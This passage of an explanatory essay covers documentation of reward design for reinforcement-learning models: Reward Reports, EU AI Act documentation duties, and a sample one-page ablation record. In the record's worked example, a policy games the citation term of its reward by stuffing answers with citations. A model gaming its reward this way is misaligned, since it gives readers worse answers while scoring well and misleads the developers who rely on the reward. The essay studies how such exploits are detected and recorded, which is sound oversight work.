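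The duty to explain design choices is more useful to a regulator. If a company dropped a reward term because an ablation showed that the policy was exploiting it, an honest explanation would have to include the ablation. This doesn't help if the company never ran one. Annex IV also mentions decisions about trade-offs, but only those that concern technical solutions for meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A choice between more citations and more correct answers might not qualify.

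The law firm Hogan Lovells advises that providers must keep this documentation up to date throughout a system's life to inform national authorities and the organizations that deploy the system. A guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, includes sections on the suitability of performance parameters and on tracking changes. These sections resemble the oversight metrics and change log of a Reward Report, but the public may never see the documentation.

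Voluntary disclosures vary widely in how much an outsider can check. OpenAI included neither reward weights nor a retraining experiment in its account of the GPT-4o update. Abdelaziz and colleagues published both for their tool-use reward, enough for a reader to notice that some of their explanations fit the numbers poorly.

### A one-page record

A record of a reward ablation can be much shorter than a full Reward Report. For the four-policy example, it might look like this:

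| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer research questions correctly, with sources that readers can check |
| Original reward | Correctness + citations, each from 0 to 1, each with a weight of 1 |
| Rejected term | Brevity: at a weight of 1, it led to terse answers once the citation term was gone |
| Held-out measure | Average rating from expert readers, fixed before training |
| Planning horizon | One answer; no measure of later effects on readers |
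| Procedure | Every arm starts from the original model, with the same prompts and number of steps |
| Runs per arm | One, because training in this example has no randomness |
| Rule for an exploited term | Its score falls and the expert rating rises when the team removes it |
| Full reward | Citation-stuffed policy, quality 0.40 |
| Without citations | Plain policy, quality 0.60; citation score falls from 1.00 to 0.30 |
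| Without correctness | Citation-stuffed policy, quality 0.40 |
| Finding | The policy exploits the citation term at this weight |
| Behaviour outside the reward | Share of sources that support their claims: not measured |
| Persistence | Return of citation-stuffing if the old reward comes back: not tested |
| New reward | Citations count only in correct answers, at a weight of 0.9; selects the balanced policy, quality 0.70 |
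| Assumption | Each policy cites equally well in right and wrong answers: not checked |
| Alternative | Plain sum with a citation weight of 0.35; also selects the balanced policy, by a smaller margin |
| Decision of value | The team accepts slightly fewer correct answers in return for more sources |
| Review again if | The starting model, training method or citation checker changes, or expert ratings fall |

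The entry on the alternative records the reward margins, which a table of quality scores would omit. Both repairs select the same policy, but under the plain sum it earns 0.875 against 0.855 for the runner-up, a lead of 0.02. With the gate, the lead is about 0.06. Real training is noisy and doesn't always find the best policy, so the wider margin is a good reason to prefer the gate. Without the entry, a later team wouldn't know that this reason depends on the unchecked assumption about how the policies cite.

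The record lists the value judgment separately because the expert ratings can hide it. The rise in quality to 0.70 partly reflects the experts' opinion of how much sources are worth, even though it looks like a pure measurement. A hospital that wanted the most correct answers possible could use the same record to argue for the plain policy.

### Cost, secrecy and unread paperwork

Developers have reasons to resist all this. The simplest is the work involved, but most of that is running the experiments, and writing a page about them takes perhaps an afternoon. Developers don't have to run every arm to keep the record. Marking an arm "not tested" is useful because it stops the next reader from assuming that somebody checked it.

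The objection is stronger against the full template. The Project Flow example has 26 entries and also has three public agencies meeting about every six weeks. That may be reasonable for a system that controls public roads, but a small team that changes its reward every week would soon fall behind. It could write one page for each change and revise the longer report less often.

Trade secrecy is a harder objection to answer. Exact weights could help a competitor, and a description of an exploit that still works could help people abuse the system. A company could give auditors the weights and training logs while publishing only the list of terms, their purposes and the held-out results. This would protect the secrets, but the confidential material would be of little use to civil-society organizations. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues name these organizations among the main audiences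 for Reward Reports, alongside trade regulators and standards bodies.

They also describe the reports as "design receipts" that could support people suing a developer. This gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep every entry vague. A company that records an exploit in April and fixes it in July has documented that it knew about the exploit for three months. The same record could help the company show that it looked for faults and acted on them, but a cautious lawyer may not want to rely on that. Entries that require a number, such as runs per arm or the score after each removal, are harder to keep vague than entries that only ask the developer to "discuss" limitations.

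Another danger is that people fill in the forms and nobody reads them. The example reports in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* suggest how this could happen. The report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in 2022, leaves the entries on measurement and engineering tricks blank, although its writers had help from Meta's team. It lists users' thumbs ratings as a performance metric but describes the reward only in terms of safety. The Project Flow report dates the discovery of the diesel problem to version 0.3 in one place and to version 0.4 in its change log. The people who designed the template wrote these reports as demonstrations, and busy companies will probably take less care.

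Even a well-kept record doesn't prevent harm by itself. In the Project Flow story, the diesel problem was in the log for more than two months before residents forced a response. The log did help officials trace the complaints to the controller once they looked.

People are more likely to read a record carefully if something depends on it. The template lets designers name events that trigger a review, such as a metric crossing a threshold or an audit demand from a group with the power to make one. For a reward ablation, the trigger could be a fall in the held-out score while the training reward is still rising, with a rule that training stops until someone has run the relevant arm. An auditor could also choose one ablated arm after the company submits its record and have it retrained with new seeds, so the company would not know in advance which entry would be checked.
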